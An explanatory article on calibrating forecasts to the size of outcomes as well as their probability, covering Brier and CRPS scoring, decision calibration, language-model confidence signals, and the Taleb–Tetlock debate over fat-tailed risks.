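# Calibrating confidence to the size of outcomes as well as their probability

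## What does it mean to calibrate confidence to the size of an outcome?

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches what happens. Weather forecasters have long used the idea. If it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, the forecaster is calibrated at 30%. Researchers now apply the same check to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can state their confidence in an answer as a number. The check counts errors but ignores their size and consequences, which matter more than the number of errors for many decisions.

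Suppose a lawyer asks a language model for help with a brief, and the model gives two answers, each with 90% confidence. The first is that a court issued a decision in March 2019, and the second is that a certain ruling supports the client's case. If the month is wrong, someone corrects a footnote, which costs perhaps $20. If the ruling does not exist, the lawyer may face sanctions and the client may lose, which costs perhaps $50,000. Both answers have a 10% chance of being wrong, but relying on them costs an average of $2 for the month and $5,000 for the ruling.

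Suppose the model makes 100 statements of each kind, all at 90% confidence, and 20 of the 200 are false. A calibration chart shows them as a single point at 90% confidence and 90% accuracy, which is where a calibrated model should be. The point is the same whether all 20 errors are wrong months, for a total loss of $400, or invented rulings, for a total loss of $1 million.

Real models also differ in this way. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested 21 models whose parameters anyone can download on 10,000 factual questions, many of them designed to provoke fabrication. Other language models graded the answers on a nine-grade scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention). Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, had the same error rate, 58.6%. Wang then fitted the rule that seismologists use for earthquakes, log₁₀ N(m) = a − b·m, where N(m) is the number of errors of severity m or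 worse. The slope b was 0.655 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.122 for Ministral-14B. On the fitted curves, each one-point increase in m divides N(m) by about 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 13 for Ministral-14B. The exact slopes may be unreliable, because the AI judges agreed only moderately with each other and little of the original ranking of models remained when Wang merged the nine grades into five. But three human raters regraded 519 answers, and their ranking of the models correlated at 0.89 with that of the AI judges.

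A stated confidence can reflect the probability of an event, the distribution of a quantity, or the expected loss from acting on the statement, and each has its own formula and test.

### The probability of an event

Write Y = 1 if a statement turns out true, Y = 0 if it turns out false, and p for the confidence attached to it. Probability calibration requires

Pr(Y = 1 | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p the forecaster uses.

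A forecaster is calibrated if, among statements made with confidence p, a share p turn out true. To check this, an evaluator sorts the statements into bins of similar confidence and draws a reliability diagram, which plots the share of true statements in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

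Averages like these can hide a good deal. Take a forecaster who makes 100 statements at 90%, of which 80 are true, and 100 at 60%, of which 70 are true. Average confidence is 75% and so is accuracy, yet both bins are off by ten points. Michael and colleagues found offsetting errors of this kind, with too much confidence on hard question sets and too little on easy ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) stops the gaps from cancelling:

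ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|,

where nₘ of the N statements fall in bin m. The forecaster in the example has an ECE of 0.10. ECE is the most common summary of calibration for language models, although its value depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. Developers often leave calibration out altogether. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked through the public reports for nine recent model families, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among them, and found no calibration results in any.

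A forecaster can have a low ECE without being useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every morning has an ECE of zero, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards forecasters for telling wetter days from drier ones. It is the average over all forecasts of (p − Y)², the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome Y, and lower is better. The forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.21. One who correctly gives half the days a 10% chance of rain and the other half a 50% chance scores 0.17, also with an ECE of zero.

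The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability q but may announce any p. With probability q it rains and the penalty is (1 − p)²; otherwise the penalty is p². The forecaster therefore expects

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the announcement, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when p = q, so announcing the true belief is the only way to get the best expected score. More generally, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a scoring rule proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than the one the forecaster believes, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were |p − Y|, a forecaster who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 from announcing 70%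 but only 0.30 from announcing 100%, and so would do better by exaggerating.

The Brier score does not measure how serious the consequences of an error are. A false statement made at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the total whether it concerned the month of a decision or the existence of a ruling.

### The distribution of a quantity

Many forecasts concern something with no natural yes or no, such as the damage from a flood or the length of a delay. A predictive distribution gives a probability to every possible value. Its cumulative form is a function F, where F(x) is the probability that the quantity Y comes out at x or below. Take a forecast of flood damage to a house with F($1,000) = 0.5, F($10,000) = 0.9 and F($100,000) = 0.99. It puts even odds on damage above $1,000, a 10% chance on damage above $10,000, and a 1% chance on damage above $100,000. Each threshold yields a yes/no forecast,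 so F amounts to a whole family of event probabilities. (Adding up the Brier score over all thresholds gives the CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score.)

Testing such a forecast takes a small trick, because every house has its own F and only one outcome. The evaluator looks up where the outcome fell within its own forecast, that is, the value F(Y). Damage of $10,000 to the house above gets 0.9. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) states the standard condition, that these values spread evenly between 0 and 1:

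Pr(F(Y) ≤ u) = u, for every u between 0 and 1.

Magnitude calibration means that forecast probabilities match observed frequencies in the tails of the distribution as well as the middle. One outcome in ten should exceed the 90% point of its forecast, and one in a hundred should exceed the 99% point. If five in a hundred exceed the 99% point, the forecaster gives large outcomes too little probability, however well the forecasts fit in the middle. An evaluator who cares mainly about large values can run the check on those alone. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) restricts the check to a range from a to b by keeping only the outcomes that fall in the range, replacing each forecast F(x) with (F(x) − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a)), and looking up the outcomes in the rescaled forecasts.

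Someone who gives every house the nationwide distribution of flood damage is like the rain forecaster who never changes the number. Their forecast passes the evenness test but gives no information specific to any one house. Statisticians therefore also ask for sharpness, meaning narrow distributions. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated.

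### The expected loss from acting

A forecaster can be right about which outcome is more likely and still give bad advice to anyone who acts on that alone. Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader whose manager wrongly sees a contradiction in predicting that the market will rise while holding a position that profits if it falls. Suppose the market has a 90% chance of rising by 1% and a 10% chance of falling by 20%. The average movement is 0.9% − 2.0% = −1.1%, so betting on a fall is sensible even though a rise is more likely.

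The expected loss of an action is the average of its possible losses, each weighted by its probability. Stakes are the amount someone loses if a particular statement or action is wrong. Insurers have a direct test of whether a stated expected loss is right, because a premium, leaving out expenses and profit, is a forecast of what the policyholder will cost. Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, write the condition as

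E[Y | premium = p] = p, for every premium p,

where Y is now the amount claimed and E stands for the average. Drivers who pay $500 must cost $500 on average. If Y can only be 0 or 1, the formula turns back into probability calibration. For other losses it leaves the frequency open: 1,000 such drivers balance the books with 500 claims of $1,000 or with one claim of $500,000. An insurer can therefore be calibrated to expected loss and know little about how often accidents happen, just as the lawyer's model can be calibrated to frequency and give no hint of the damage.

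Most forecasters do not quote a premium. They give probabilities, and users combine these with their own losses. Decision calibration, which Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, asks whether that arithmetic comes out right. Let a be the action a user picks after seeing the prediction, and ℓ(y, a) the loss if the outcome is y. The condition is

E[ℓ(Ŷ, a)] = E[ℓ(Y, a)],

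where Ŷ is an outcome drawn from the predicted probabilities and Y is the real one. The left side is the loss a user can compute in advance, and the right side is the loss the user goes on to suffer.

Ordinary calibration already achieves this for some users. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a model choosing among several answers, calibrated confidence in the top answer is equivalent to decision calibration for a narrow family of users who lose nothing on a right answer, one unit on any wrong answer, and a fixed smaller amount on "I don't know". For yes/no outcomes, the equivalence covers more users. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) proves that probability calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for every user with one fixed loss for a false alarm and another for a miss. A user who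 repeatedly faces the same yes/no choice, with known and constant losses, therefore needs only probability calibration. Such choices are among the narrow binary bets that Taleb exempts when he dismisses calibration in frequency as an academic exercise.

Neither proof covers the lawyer, because both assume a loss that depends only on the outcome and the action, while the cost of the lawyer's errors changes from one statement to the next. Going by the stated 90%, the lawyer would expect ten wrong months and ten invented rulings, for a loss of $500,200. If all 20 errors fall on rulings, the loss is $1 million, about twice the forecast, even though the model is perfectly calibrated overall. One remedy is to require calibration within each group of cases as well as overall, which Denuit and colleagues call multicalibration. Checked separately, the statements about rulings would be 80% accurate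 at 90% confidence, revealing the miscalibration. A more ambitious remedy is to require that, among all cases with the same predicted distribution, outcomes follow that distribution. This guarantees correct loss estimates for any loss that depends on outcome and action, but Zhao and colleagues note that the data needed to verify it can grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes.

### How a language model expresses confidence

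All these tests take the stated confidence as given. With a language model, the evaluator first has to decide what counts as the model's confidence.

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact text. An evaluator can also ask the model the same question many times and count how often each answer comes back. Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states in its text, either as a number the evaluator asks for, such as "80% sure", or as a hedge, such as "probably" or "I believe". Behaviour can also indicate confidence, especially abstention, when the model declines to answer or act. Chatbot users normally see only the text and the behaviour. Token probabilities are available mainly to developers and researchers.

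These signals often disagree. In the tests that *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes, average verbal confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token-probability confidence on the same questions, and exceeded accuracy by even more. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that token probabilities accounted for only 4.9% of the variation in verbal confidence. But Michael and colleagues found the two about equally well calibrated in GPT-4o and two Llama models, with verbal confidence slightly better. They warn that their models reasoned in writing before answering, which distorts the token probabilities. Once the text contains "the answer should be C", the token C is nearly certain. Earlier comparisons also disagree, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) offers a possible explanation: the signal that looks better can change with the method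 of measurement, even when the answers stay the same. Saying that a model "is calibrated" therefore tells readers little unless they know which signal was measured.

Models draw on more than one kind of confidence when they decide whether to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without the option to abstain and then with it. Token-based and verbal confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, yet each helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for the other.

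Abstention also differs from a stated probability. A figure of 90% should express belief alone, while the decision to answer or abstain also depends on how bad an error would be. The four models declined between 27% and 82% of the questions, and when the researchers told them how sure to be before answering, they differed widely in how much weight they gave their own confidence. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that the models implicitly weigh a wrong answer and a needless refusal differently. Their experiment attached no penalty to either, so it can't show whether this is true.

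## Why can good probabilities go with bad estimates of size?

People who judge the chance of a loss well may still judge its size badly. The trader who expected the market to rise but bet on a fall had to get both the chance and the size right.

Taleb argues that for many quantities, from war deaths to company sales, the gap between judging probability and judging size is too large to ignore. He objects to treating good scores on yes/no questions as evidence that forecasters understand risk. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his forecasting tournaments, thinks Taleb misunderstands what the tournaments are for.

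### The loss above a threshold

Let X be a loss, K a threshold, and P(K) the probability that X exceeds K. If f is the probability density of X, outcomes above K contribute

G = ∫ x·f(x) dx, over all x above K,

to the average loss. Statisticians call G a partial expectation, because it leaves out everything below the threshold. A tempting shortcut is to multiply the threshold by the chance of exceeding it, which gives K·P(K). The shortcut is exact only if the harm stops growing at K, as it does for a bet that pays a fixed sum. Taleb compares it to health insurance that pays the same lump sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness.

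Banks face the same problem with value at risk, the loss they estimate they have, say, a 1% chance of exceeding. It shows where the worst 1% of outcomes begins, but not how bad they get.

The difference between G and the shortcut has an exact form. Split any loss x above K into K itself and the excess, x − K. The first part contributes K·P(K). The excess consists of many small steps from K up to x, and a loss covers the step at height t only if it exceeds t, which happens with probability P(t). Adding up the steps gives

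G = K·P(K) + ∫ P(t) dt, over all t above K.

This identity is central to the argument of *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023). The shortcut drops the second term, which can be much larger than the first.

Take K = 100 and a 1% chance of exceeding it, so that the shortcut gives 1. The second term depends on how fast the probabilities fall beyond 100. In a Pareto distribution, the standard model of a fat tail, they fall as a power of the size:

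P(x) = 0.01 × (100/x)^α, for x above 100.

The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower index means a fatter tail. The second term equals 1/(α − 1), which is 2 for an index of 1.5 and about 6.7 for an index of 1.15. The table compares these with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero.

| Distribution, with a 1% chance of exceeding 100 | Shortcut K·P(K) | True value G | Average loss when it exceeds 100 |
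|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 1.15 | 115 |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 300 |
| Pareto, index 1.15 | 1 | 7.7 | 767 |
| Pareto, index 1.1 | 1 | 11 | 1,100 |

A forecaster who says 1% is perfectly calibrated in every row and expects the same Brier score.

The shortcut becomes more accurate further out in a Gaussian tail. At three standard deviations, the true value is only about 9% above the shortcut. In a Pareto tail, the ratio of the true value to the shortcut is α/(α − 1) at every threshold. If α is 1.5, losses above 100 average 300 and losses above 1,000 average 3,000. This is why Taleb says that a "collapse" or "disaster" has no typical size under fat tails, and that a yes/no forecast of one is a poor guide to how much protection to buy.

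The mean is finite only if the tail index α is above 1, and the variance only if α is above 2. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, cite an estimate of α below 1 for pandemic deaths, which would make G infinite at every threshold. The number of deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the real average is finite, but it depends heavily on pandemics larger than any on record. Even a finite average can be impractical to estimate. Taleb and his colleagues say it would take 10¹⁴ observations of a Pareto variable with an index of about 1.13 to estimate its average as reliably as 30 observations would for a Gaussian variable.

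Probability and expected loss can move in opposite directions. Taleb takes a lognormal variable, which is always positive and has a long upper tail, and increases its spread while holding its average fixed. If the average is 100 and the spread parameter σ rises from 0.5 to 2, the chance of exceeding 100 falls from 40% to 16%, but the amount that outcomes above 100 contribute to the average rises from 60 to 84. Venture capital is similar because riskier projects succeed less often but pay more when they do.

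Harm may also grow faster than the quantity that people forecast. Taleb describes a fund that earns 1 − x² a day, where x is the day's price movement in standard deviations, and that predicts an average movement below 1. In a week with five movements of 1 and two of 0, the fund gains 2. In a week with six movements of 0 and one of 5, it loses 18. The average movement is 0.71 in both weeks, so the prediction is right both times. Morgan Stanley made a related mistake in 2007. It correctly anticipated a fall in the housing market, but its position gained from a mild decline and lost from a severe one, and the bank lost $10 billion.

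Taleb also uses the gap to question a well-known finding in psychology, that people overestimate small probabilities. With an index of 1.5, someone who says 3% when the true probability is 1% and multiplies by the threshold gets the right expected loss. For the distribution in which 20% of people own 80% of the land, the stated probability would have to be more than seven times the true one. People who exaggerate the chance of a flood may therefore be including its severity in the number. Taleb does not test whether they do, and he accepts the original finding for experiments with known odds and fixed prizes. A listener also can't tell from such a number whether the speaker expects frequent floods or severe ones.

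### Small errors in probability, large errors in size

So far we have assumed that the probability is exactly right. In 2023, Taleb and his co-authors showed what happens when it is slightly wrong. They calculate the size of loss that has a given probability P of being exceeded. In a Pareto tail with index α, that size is proportional to P^(−1/α). With an index of 1.5, if the loss for a probability of 1% is 100, the loss is 464 for 0.1% and 2,154 for 0.01%. A forecaster who mistakes a 0.01% event for a 1% event is off by less than one percentage point, which adds only about 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, but the corresponding loss is off by a factor of more than 20.

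Taleb and colleagues then treat the probability itself as uncertain and give it a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, a and b. They prove that the matching size has a finite average only if α is greater than 1/a. They therefore conclude that the error in the probability can be "small and controlled" while the error in the quantity is infinite.

How much this matters depends on a, which governs how much weight the curve puts near zero. If the index stays at 1.5 and the probability averages 1%, then with a = 10 and b = 990, the standard deviation of the probability is about 0.3 percentage points and the average size is finite. With a = 0.5 and b = 49.5, the standard deviation is 1.4 points and the average size is infinite. That standard deviation is larger than the forecast itself, and this forecaster cannot rule out a true probability of practically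 zero. Infinite errors come from not knowing the probability's order of magnitude, while many small errors are harmless.

The result also concerns estimating the size that corresponds to a fixed probability, whereas tournament forecasters estimate the probability of exceeding a fixed size, such as 100 deaths. Errors in that probability have a limited effect on the expected loss. If the shape of the tail is known, G is proportional to P(K), so a forecast that is too high by a tenth makes the expected loss too high by a tenth.

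### The reply from the tournaments

Tetlock's research team became prominent through a four-year tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events, and the team identified the most accurate, whom it called superforecasters. In 2020 Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo dismissed this work as a "masquerade". They accused the team of using sports-like contests to estimate how likely extreme outcomes are, when it should have used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that infers the shape of a distribution's tail from the largest observations.

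Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the tournaments never had that goal. IARPA wanted analysts to give better answers to questions that would soon resolve, so that they could learn from their mistakes. Its question writers looked for events they considered between 10% and 90% likely, such as the fall of the Assad regime in 2013, because nearly everyone gets very easy questions right and almost no one can get better at very hard ones. On more than 400 such questions, Tetlock's forecasters had average Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than those of the control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. These results are strong evidence of skill in that range, but they don't show how well the forecasters would judge events with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

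In their reply, Tetlock and his co-authors also distinguish accuracy from the decision to raise an alarm. Every warning system has to accept more false alarms to miss fewer events, but better forecasters can catch the same share of events with fewer false alarms. In an illustration based roughly on their data, they suppose that policymakers want to catch half of all real threats. Policymakers would then have to accept false alarms in 16% of the cases where nothing happens if they used superforecasters, and in 31% if they used ordinary forecasters. To catch 84% of threats, they would have to accept 50% and 67%. How many false alarms to accept for the sake of catching more threats is a value judgment for policymakers. On their account, Taleb wants a very sensitive alarm and tournaments make any alarm more accurate, so the two programmes complement each other.

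This division of labour leaves out the need to forecast how bad a missed event would be. Where to set the alarm depends on that severity, which is partly a question of fact. The illustration counts each threat as one event, so two teams that both caught 84% of conflicts would get the same score even if one missed only border skirmishes and the other missed the large wars.

The argument about precaution is harder for Taleb to answer. Taleb and colleagues had argued in 2020 that for fat-tailed risks that can spread and multiply, such as pandemics, society should demand evidence of no harm before it relaxes. Tetlock and colleagues point out that anyone with a frightening enough story could then block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. To dismiss some stories and act on others, people have to judge how likely they are, even if they never state a number. The 2020 paper limits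 precaution to these risks, but someone must still judge how likely a new technology is to pose one.

Tetlock and his co-authors concede in return that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods for improving forecasts to fall towards zero as events become rarer. No one had tested how well superforecasters cope with extreme risks, and they write that neither side knows where the improvement stops. They also agree that estimating the chance of a war with millions of deaths calls for full probability distributions and scoring rules with severe penalties for missing very unlikely events.

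### The rejoinder

In 2023, Taleb and his co-authors repeated that P(K) and G behave differently, and concluded that being good at predicting P(K) "provides no information" on G. They also rejected the idea that the two programmes complement each other. Both sides cite *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), in which Taleb and Tetlock warned that using yes/no bets to insure against losses of varying size "can be disastrous". Tetlock reads the paper as recognising that the programmes are complementary, while Taleb reads it as denying this for fat-tailed quantities. The warning is compatible with both readings, since a bet can fail as insurance and still provide useful information. Each side also asked about the other's success in making money, which has no bearing on the mathematics.

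The rejoinder's best practical question is whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any difference. It can if the decision is close. Suppose a precaution costs $1.6 billion and would prevent a loss of $10 billion. It is worth buying only if the chance of conflict is above 16%, so the refinement would change the government's best choice from declining to buying, with an expected gain of $100 million. At most other costs, the refinement wouldn't change the decision. The calculation also depends on the $10 billion estimate, and if conflicts vary in size as much as Taleb believes, an error in that estimate could easily matter more than two percentage points of probability. Tetlock's own example is more favourable to forecasting, because it involves a tenfold change in probability, which would alter many more decisions. He and his co-authors ask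 what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

### One threshold or many

Yes/no probabilities carry information about size. In the identity that Taleb and his co-authors use to argue otherwise, the second term, ∫ P(t) dt, consists entirely of such probabilities. A forecaster who knows the chance of exceeding every threshold above K knows G exactly. One probability gives little information about size because it is only one point on the curve. The 2020 paper therefore goes too far when it calls exceedance probabilities "essentially useless for risk management". Taleb had already noted that an infinite series of yes/no bets can reproduce any payoff, though he thought this turned a prediction market into an ordinary financial market.

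Real markets now do part of this with a handful of bets. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, sells contracts that pay $1 if, for example, monthly inflation exceeds 0.3%, with separate contracts for other thresholds, such as 0.2% and 0.4%. Suppose the 0.3% contract costs 25 cents and the 0.4% contract costs 8 cents. These prices imply a 17% chance that inflation will be above 0.3% but no higher than 0.4%, ignoring fees and traders' attitudes to risk. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) find in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* that distributions built this way are well calibrated for important economic variables.

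Probabilities can reveal risks that a single best estimate hides. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) examined 85 inflation releases. When the previous figure had come in 0.1 percentage points above economists' forecasts, the market probability of inflation above 0.3% was about 4.7 percentage points higher, even after allowing for the economists' current forecast. The market's average estimate stayed close to that forecast. The probabilities of high inflation also helped predict which releases would turn out high.

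Estimates of size are weakest above the highest threshold. If the last contract covers inflation above 0.5%, its price gives the probability that inflation will exceed 0.5%, but not by how much. Angelini has to assume a typical value for this open-ended range, and notes that the choice affects the mean and the spread when the range holds much of the probability. The assumption causes limited error for monthly inflation, which rarely takes extreme values, but it can determine the estimate for a fat-tailed loss.

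Suppose a forecaster in the Pareto examples gives correct probabilities for every threshold from 100 to 1,600. With an index of 1.5, these account for 2.5 of the true expected loss of 3. With an index of 1.15, they account for only 3.3 of 7.7, and the rest depends on probabilities beyond 1,600, which losses exceed about once in 2,400 cases. To account for 90% of the total, the forecaster would need thresholds up to about 4,400 in the first case and 180 million in the second, where the chance of exceeding the last threshold is below one in a billion. Probabilities at many thresholds therefore solve the problem in principle and for moderately fat tails, but for the fattest tails they require forecasting the rare events where Tetlock and his co-authors expect skill to fade.

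Forecasters still seem to have some skill just below 10%. In an article by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist and co-author of research on the precision of forecasts, says that forecasters gained most from precise numbers when they described very small probabilities. His example is the difference between 5% and 2%, which is still far from one in a million. At the very low end, the wording of the question also matters. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament on such risks, wrote that the team was surprised by how much the public's answers depended on whether a survey asked for probabilities or odds. The employee expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters. The answers are also difficult to check, because no proper scoring rule can distinguish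 the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, as *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) notes.

Extreme value theory, Taleb's preferred method, has an advantage beyond the last usable threshold. It estimates the tail index from past extremes and extends the curve to sizes that no one has observed. Its results are also exceedance probabilities, so they can be combined with those from forecasters. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a loss above 100 at 2% this year because of recent news, and historical data suggest an index of 1.5. The expected loss from such outcomes is then 100 × 0.02 × 3 = 6, where 3 is the multiplier α/(α − 1) for an index α of 1.5. Calculating this figure requires both the forecast and the historical data. The method is only as good as the estimate of the index, and the multiplier is extremely sensitive when the index is near 1. It is 6 for an index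 of 1.2 and 11 for an index of 1.1. If the two are equally likely, the right multiplier is their average, 8.5, which is higher than the 7.7 given by the middle index of 1.15.

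## How is a forecast of a quantity scored?

A forecast of a quantity can be a single number, a range or a full distribution. Each form needs its own score, and the choice of score affects which answer a sensible forecaster gives.

### A single number

Suppose a flood will do $100,000 of damage to one house in a hundred this year and none to the rest, and no one can tell which. The mean damage is $1,000 per house and the median is zero. If x is the forecast for every house and Y is the outcome, the absolute error, |x − Y|, averages $1,000 for a forecast of zero and $1,980 for a forecast of $1,000, so it favours the median here. The squared error, (x − Y)², favours the mean, because it averages 99 million for a forecast of $1,000 and 100 million for a forecast of zero.

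The same is true of other distributions. The expected squared error is

E[(x − Y)²] = (x − E[Y])² + variance of Y,

which is smallest when x equals the mean. With absolute error, raising x by a dollar adds a dollar of error whenever the outcome lies below x and removes a dollar whenever it lies above. The two effects balance at the median, where the outcome is as likely to fall below as above.

Anyone whose loss is proportional to the size of the outcome needs the mean. If each unit of Y causes a loss of c, the expected loss is E[cY] = c·E[Y], which can't be calculated from the median alone. In the insurance example, the median damage is $0, so an insurer that charged every house the median would collect nothing and pay out $100,000.

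Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price to show what happens when the score doesn't match the task. A "statistician" forecast the true mean each day, an "optimist" always said 5, and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. The statistician had the best squared error, but the pessimist won on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. The optimist won when the error was measured as a percentage of the forecast. When it was measured as a percentage of the outcome, the pessimist won easily, and an even smaller forecast would have scored better. This last measure is common in business. Between 44% and 52% of respondents used it in three surveys that Gneiting cites. The remedy is to tell forecasters the score in advance, or to ask for a specific number, such as the mean, and use a score that rewards it. A statistician who knew that the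 score was absolute error would have forecast 0.455 times the mean and won with 0.86.

But squared error gives the right answer only a 1% better score in the flood example, because the one damaged house accounts for nearly all of the error. For a Pareto tail with an index between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the expected squared error is infinite. Other scores also reward forecasting the mean, and Gneiting gives their general formula. One of them, for a positive forecast x and an outcome Y, is Y/x + ln x. Its expected value is smallest when x is the mean, and it is finite whenever the mean is. No score of this kind rewards an honest forecast of the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, which banks often want.

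### Quantiles and ranges

Absolute error treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike. Pinball loss, also called quantile loss, weights them differently. For a forecast q of the level that the outcome has probability τ of staying below, the loss is

τ(Y − q) if Y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − Y) if Y is below q.

With τ = 0.95, each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast q adds 19 times as much to the loss as each unit by which it falls short. The expected loss is lowest when the outcome has a 95% chance of falling below q. With τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, and the best forecast is again the median.

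Two forecasts of how long a building project will last are both normal distributions centred on 100 days, but the narrow one has a standard deviation of 10 days and the wide one 30. Reduced to a single number, both forecasts are 100 days, so no score for single numbers can distinguish them. Their 95th percentiles are 116.4 and 149.3 days. If the project takes 100 days, the pinball loss at that level is 0.8 for the narrow forecast and 2.5 for the wide one. If it takes 130 days, the losses are 12.9 and 1.0.

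The interval score, or Winkler score, applies the same idea to a range. Let L and U be the ends of an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, with equal chances of missing on either side. The score is

(U − L) + (2/α)(L − Y) if Y is below L, or (U − L) + (2/α)(Y − U) if Y is above U,

and simply U − L if the outcome falls inside. Lower is better. For a 90% interval α is 0.1, so each day outside the interval costs as much as 20 extra days of width. The narrow forecast's interval runs from 83.6 to 116.4 days and the wide one's from 50.7 to 149.3. At 100 days they score 32.9 and 98.7, and at 130 days 303.9 and 98.7.

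The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two ends, multiplied by 2/α, so forecasters do best by reporting the ends they believe in. The score doesn't measure what they believe about outcomes beyond those ends, so two people with the same 90% interval get the same score even if only one of them thinks the project could last three years.

### The whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses every threshold. Waghmare and Ziegel trace it to a 1976 paper by the decision analysts James Matheson and Robert Winkler. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, then

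CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{Y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{Y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise. The integrand is the Brier score for the yes/no question "Will the project take at most x days?" Suppose it takes 130 days. At the threshold of 120 days, the narrow forecast gave a 98% chance of finishing by then, for a penalty of 0.96. The wide forecast gave 75%, for a penalty of 0.56. Adding up such penalties over all thresholds gives a score in days.

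For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has an exact solution, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give as

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (Y − μ)/σ,

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. At 100 days the narrow forecast scores 2.3 and the wide one 7.0. At 130 days they score 24.4 and 18.1.

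Many forecasters have no formula for their distribution, only a set of samples, such as several runs of a weather model or repeated answers from a language model. For them the score has a second, equivalent form:

CRPS = E|X − Y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and Y is the outcome. Suppose five samples are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 days and the project takes 130. The samples miss by 30 days on average. The average distance between two draws, counting the cases where both are the same sample, is 16 days. The CRPS is therefore 30 − 8 = 22. The second term gives credit for spread, while the first makes spread costly unless it brings samples closer to the outcome. If all the samples are the same, the second term vanishes and the CRPS is the absolute error. Someone who has to give a single number and expects to be scored by CRPS should therefore give the median.

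The CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels τ. When forecasters report only some quantiles, evaluators can approximate the CRPS with the weighted interval score, which *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes. The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions of cases and deaths, asked teams for 23 quantiles.

The main complaint about the CRPS is leniency. It stays finite even if the forecaster called the outcome impossible, and *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that whether this is desirable depends on the application. In the building example, the wide forecast's advantage grows as the delay gets longer, but it never exceeds 11.3 days. At 200 days the scores are 94.4 and 83.1, although the narrow forecast put that outcome ten standard deviations away. (A weighted version of the CRPS can give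 large thresholds more influence.)

The logarithmic score is much harsher. It is −ln f(Y), where f is the forecast's probability density, and for a normal forecast it equals ln(σ√(2π)) + z²/2. At 100 days the narrow forecast scores 3.22 and the wide one 4.32. The difference of 1.10 is ln 3, because the narrow forecast's density is three times as high at that outcome. At 130 days the scores are 7.72 and 4.82, and the wide forecast's density is 18 times as high as the narrow one's. At 200 days the scores are 53.2 and 9.9.

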